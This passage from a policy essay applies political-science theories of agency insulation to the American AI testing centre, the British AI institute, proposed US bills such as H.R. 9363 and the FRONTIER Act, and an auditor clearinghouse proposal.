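The American centre fits Moe's prediction. The commerce secretary changed its mission by announcement, the White House replaced a new head within four days, and officials halted most of its publications with an instruction to staff. None of this needed Congress. The same administration found the consumer bureau harder to shrink because a statute listed its duties. The comparison is rough, because the bureau also had far more employees and a union ready to sue.

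Britain's institute had no statute either, yet most of its work continued after Labour won the 2024 election. This is consistent with Moe's theory, which concerns what a new government can do to an agency, whether or not it chooses to. Labour apparently wanted only to narrow the institute's mission, and it did so without legislation.

The timing of events in Washington fits poorly with any theory that treats elections as the main danger. The worst disruption came in 2026, under the same president and commerce secretary who had kept the centre running the year before. Moe expected presidents of either party to draw decisions towards themselves. His account of presidents explains the disruption better than his account of rival interest groups does. It also better explains the informal reporting to the White House that PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) describes.

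Horn's prediction is harder to check, because nobody publishes what supporters would have invested if the body had been better protected. A company that doubts the testing programme will last has less reason to pay for, say, a secure system that lets government testers examine its models.

The American record is at least consistent with this. Congress gave the centre about an eighth of the British institute's budget, and companies offered voluntary agreements that they could easily leave. Paul Christiano, the centre's head of AI safety, left around the same time as its director, Chris Fall. But Congress may have had other priorities, and the two men may have left for reasons unrelated to the centre's prospects. Companies also have a legal reason to be wary of voluntary commitments. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a note to the law firm's clients, advises them to think carefully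 before making such commitments, which must be consistent with what they tell Congress and state attorneys general.

Testing de Figueiredo's prediction requires deciding who the two sides are. If they are the parties, they are closely matched, since the presidency changed hands in 2017, 2021 and 2025. His model then predicts that either both parties will insulate agencies or neither will. So far neither has done much. Biden's officials created the institute without protections, and Republicans and Democrats have since agreed on a House bill that adds few.

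If the sides are safety campaigners and the AI industry, the campaigners look weaker in Washington, and they have fought hardest to keep state laws. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brad Carson, president of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), calls a federal override of those laws a "generational mistake". Dozens of separate state laws would be a clumsy way to regulate models that companies sell everywhere. De Figueiredo's model would explain why a weak group accepts the clumsiness, because one hostile government could not dismantle all the laws at once. Carson gives a simpler reason, which is that the states have acted while Congress has stalled.

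By Patashnik's prediction, the British institute is better placed to survive than the American centre. AI companies credit the institute with finding flaws in their models, and Britain's cybersecurity agency uses its work. In Washington, the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the domestic cybersecurity agency received orders to develop their own tests, so they would lose less if the centre closed. A practical measure of dependence would be how much a company or agency would have to build for itself if the body closed. Three years is also a short time for such ties to form, given that airlines built most of their hubs over the decade after deregulation.

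### Do theories about regulators apply to testers?

Lewis and others usually measure unfriendly turnover by a change of party, which is a poor measure for AI because the issue divides both parties. In 2025 President Trump and leading Republicans wanted to override state AI laws through the annual defence bill. MeriTalk reports that Congress left the proposal out after strong resistance from both parties. The draft federal law that appeared the next June had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Democrats attacked its limits on state laws, while Republicans said regulation could harm innovation. A change of commerce secretary or White House adviser could therefore matter more to the centre than some elections.

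The testing bodies also have few powers to protect. The American and British bodies don't impose the fines or inspections that a regulator's opponents want to stop. They do have skilled staff, permission to publish and access to unreleased models, but a fixed term for the director would not secure any of these.

The National Transportation Safety Board may be a closer parallel to AI safety bodies than the regulatory commissions that Moe and de Figueiredo had in mind. It investigates accidents and makes recommendations, and other agencies decide whether to act on them. A body that only reports makes fewer enemies, so it may need less protection. But it also has fewer defenders who would lose money if it closed. The Office of Technology Assessment had few such defenders when Congress defunded it in 1995.

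### A statute with little insulation

The AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, would put the American centre into law. The House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026. By early August, Modern Action, a website that explains bills, had recorded no further step. The bill lapses unless Congress passes it before new members take office on 3 January 2027.

The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the version before the committee, would rename the body again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The commerce secretary would appoint the director, who would have no fixed term and no protection from removal. Testing would stay voluntary. The centre could not regulate, and it could not publish information from a company without that company's consent.

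Much of what happened in 2026 would still have been lawful under this bill. A secretary could have replaced the director after four days. Officials could probably have halted the reports too, because the bill says only that the director "may" publish an evaluation. That reading is an inference, since no court has interpreted the text.

The bill contains some protection. It lists evaluations that the director "shall" carry out, including tests of American and foreign models, and a court might hold a later secretary to that list. The director could send advice straight to the National Security Council, and the White House would have to include the director whenever it brought agencies together on AI policy. If that requirement had been in force when the Commerce Department blocked Anthropic's models, the centre would have had a stronger claim to take part in the decision.

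The bill protects the center's funding less well. It authorises $20 million a year, twice the amount for 2026, but Congress would still have to vote the money annually. The bill also caps the number of specially paid experts at 15. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, proposed $100 million a year and no cap, then withdrew both amendments because nobody yet knew the right numbers. The committee's chairman also favoured a larger budget.

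The whole section would expire five years after it became law. By Horn's arithmetic, that limit would cut the value of the farmers' law from $100 million to about $41 million, if the law otherwise had a 90 per cent chance of surviving each further year. A sunset also reverses the advantage that Moe saw in veto points. The centre's defenders would have to win at every veto point to renew the law, so its opponents could block renewal at any of them.

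### From the Obernolte–Trahan draft to the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a broader draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, on 4 June 2026. It would have given the centre $300 million over three years and let it pay experts more than normal government salaries. In exchange, it would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years.

On 23 July they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes it as the legislative text for one part of the draft. The bill was still before House committees in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Like the other bill, it will lapse in January unless Congress acts.

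The bill does not mention the centre. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office explains that a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules, receive incident reports and license private organisations to check the developers' work. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that one line in the definitions creates this post. The commerce secretary would fill it without a Senate vote. The bill provides no budget and no special hiring power, although three sets of rules would be due within 180 days.

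Moe would expect opponents to bargain for a weak office with a heavy workload. The drafting history suggests a less deliberate cause. The earlier draft gave most of these tasks to the centre's director, and according to the essay, the sponsors moved them to a new post without creating an office to support it.

The bill's rules would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with heavier duties for developers with larger revenues and AI budgets. The Under Secretary could raise these thresholds but never lower them, which looks more like a concession to industry. Even a friendly official could not extend the law to a smaller model that turned out to be dangerous. A hostile one could try to shrink its coverage by raising the thresholds. The bill offers some defence against this by requiring that the thresholds still reach developers whose work presents catastrophic risk.

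Two other features might help the law last. The first is that developers with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in recent AI spending would have to hire one of the licensed checkers. The checkers would then have staff, contracts and income that depended on the law, much as airlines had hubs that depended on deregulation. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, already supports the bill, and its policy director, Nat Purser, praised the "strong auditing provisions" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. The second feature is that state attorneys general could seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. At the consumer bureau, state enforcement proved harder for Washington to stop than federal enforcement.

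In return, the FRONTIER Act would ban new state rules about catastrophic risk reporting, audits and incidents. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to that ban and to the lack of a channel for whistleblowers. The ban would also make the Act weaker as insurance. If a later government neglected the Act, states could enforce its existing terms but could not write stronger ones.

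### A clearinghouse for auditors

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) assumes that independent federal agencies can no longer do this work neutrally. It attributes this to *Slaughter* and to the 2024 ruling in *Loper Bright*, which ended judges' practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws. It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors and assign them to AI companies, so that no company could choose a lenient one. Companies that opted in would fund the system through fees. As of late September 2026, the proposal was a policy memo, not a bill.

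The plan gives technical judgements to auditors outside the government, whom a president cannot simply dismiss. But he could still appoint the officials who accredit them, and a hostile government could accredit weak auditors or remove strict ones from the list. American company audits already have a similar system, in which a board oversees accounting firms. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down the double layer of removal protection that shielded the board's members from the president.

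Voluntary fees create a different weakness, because if three companies provide most of the money, each can threaten to leave after a bad audit. Compulsory fees, like the charges on developers in New York's law, would be safer. A voluntary scheme might still succeed if customers or insurers came to demand accredited audits, because a company that left would then lose business. Under Patashnik's theory, that demand would be the main sign that the scheme could last.

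### What protection would cost a testing body

*Slaughter* removed one device and weakened another, but a coalition could still choose among several. Nobody has measured the drawbacks in this table, which are judgements about how each device would affect a body that studies fast-changing technology.

| Protection | Position after *Slaughter* | Likely cost to a testing body |
|---|---|---|
| Removal protection for the head | Doubtful in the executive branch, especially for a body that regulates | Small, although a head with outdated skills could stay too long |
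| General duty to test and report | Available | Small, if the law allows secrecy for results that would help attackers |
| Technical thresholds in the statute | Available | Large, because new methods can make a fixed number obsolete |
| Public notice and comment before each new test | Available | Large, since models may change before the procedure ends |
| Compulsory fees from developers | Available, but Congress can lower them | Small in flexibility, though the body would rely on the companies it tests |
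| Court enforcement of duties | Available | Moderate, because lawsuits take staff time and may outlast the model in dispute |
| A place in the legislative branch | Available for research and advice | No enforcement powers, and a hostile Congress could close it |

In de Figueiredo's model, these drawbacks lower α, the share of a programme's value that remains after insulation. Rigid rules for AI tests would also lose value as the technology changed. The next table shows the lowest α at which a group would choose insulation when its rival has none. It extends the earlier calculation of a steady loss to faster rates of change and to an evenly placed group, with the other assumptions unchanged (δ = 0.9 and β = 0.6).

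| Value lost each four-year term | Group that wins one election in five | Group that wins half the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| 5 per cent | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| 10 per cent | 0.72 | Never insulates |
| 20 per cent | Never insulates | Never insulates |

A group with an even chance of winning stops insulating once an insulated policy loses more than about 6 per cent of its value a term, even if insulation does no harm at first. The group that usually loses keeps insulating until the loss reaches about 19 per cent. A fixed list of AI tests could easily lose more than that in one year. Fast change therefore gives every group less reason to choose a rigid design, including the weak groups that de Figueiredo expected to want it most.

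By the same calculation, a group has more reason to protect the parts of a law that lose value slowly. A duty to test the most capable models and report the results might lose only 2 per cent of its value per term, and an evenly placed group would then insulate it at any α above 0.79. The House bill partly follows this approach by fixing the duties while letting the director update the definition of the systems they cover. Even so, the House Science Committee was already adding new subjects. Its list of amendments includes one, approved by voice vote, that requires the centre to assess trends in AI systems that do AI research on their own.

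Flexible definitions let an agency adapt to new AI systems, but they also let a hostile director define the covered systems so narrowly that few remain. Congress could reduce this risk with a relative rule, such as one requiring tests of the ten most capable models on the market each year. The rule would still apply as models improve, and a director would find it harder to evade than a definition he writes himself. Officials would still have to decide how to rank the models.

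### What do the companies want?

The AI industry seems unusual among regulated industries because some of its companies have asked for a stronger government tester. OpenAI has called for more money and support for the centre. Chamber of Progress, a technology policy coalition, wants the new Congress to write federal standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). The Federation of American Scientists says private industry is among those who agree that someone other than the developer should test models before release.

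Companies have good commercial reasons for this. Unlike companies, government testers can use classified information about weapons and cyberattacks. A favourable report may reassure customers. Dealing with one federal tester would also be cheaper than dealing with many states. If these benefits are large enough, companies will defend the centre as airlines came to defend deregulation.

But a weak body could provide nearly all of these benefits. OpenAI's request costs the company little, because taxpayers would provide the money. Under the House bill, a company could decline to be tested, keep its information out of public reports and stop any government from using that information to regulate it. Companies may have wanted those terms, or the sponsors may have offered them because companies wouldn't volunteer secrets to a regulator. The bill's text fits both explanations. Moe had the same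 difficulty interpreting court-like procedures, because an agency's supporters and opponents could both want them.

More demanding commitments would distinguish the two motives. A company that wants a strong tester should accept compulsory access, an auditor it did not choose, publication of unwelcome results, and fees. One that wants only the appearance of oversight should support a bigger budget for the tester but resist those requirements. Patashnik and Zelizer's account of the banks after 2010 suggests that companies could instead defend the body's existence while working to limit its powers. That seems the most likely outcome on present evidence, though individual companies may differ.

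### Divided government from January 2027

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. WilmerHale counted 256 of the 435 House seats for them, with a few races still open, and 55 of the 100 Senate seats. They will need five Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. They would need 12 Republican senators and about 34 House Republicans to override a veto.

These numbers are close to the thresholds in the dispute over Lewis's work. The Democrats will have about 59 per cent of the House, within his usual range of 57 to 63, but their 55 per cent of the Senate is below the 60 or so at which the effect he found appeared there. His results therefore only mildly support the prediction that this Congress will insulate new agencies.

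The president's veto matters more. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects any AI law to need the approval of an administration that prefers light regulation, and welcomes this as a chance for a modest compromise. Moe's reasoning implies that a president would object most to a body he could not direct, so he is more likely to sign a bill that gives the centre money and duties but leaves its head under his control. The House bill already does roughly this.

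Congress could attach such a bill to legislation that the president wants. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, notes that most federal AI legislation enacted since late 2022 has passed as part of the annual defence bill. Creating a small testing centre this way is easier than creating a new regulator, because any serious dispute puts the whole defence bill at risk.

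Congress can oversee the centre without the president's signature. WilmerHale expects lawmakers to ask how the centre's mission has changed since its two name changes, and how the loss of leaders and staff has affected its independence. Committees could also demand evaluations that the centre has not published. Hearings might restore some of the outside attention the centre lost when it stopped publishing reports, at least until the public turns to another subject.

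Many Democrats want more than hearings. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reports that in September some of them asked the Speaker to delay a recess until Congress passed AI safeguards. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee has since proposed her own framework for catastrophic risks. The details of such bills could help distinguish between the theories. If Democrats mainly fear the present administration, as Lewis's account suggests, they should want limits on White House control now and may let them expire when it leaves office in January 2029. If they want insurance against later opponents, they should want protections that last well beyond then, even though those would also bind a Democratic president.
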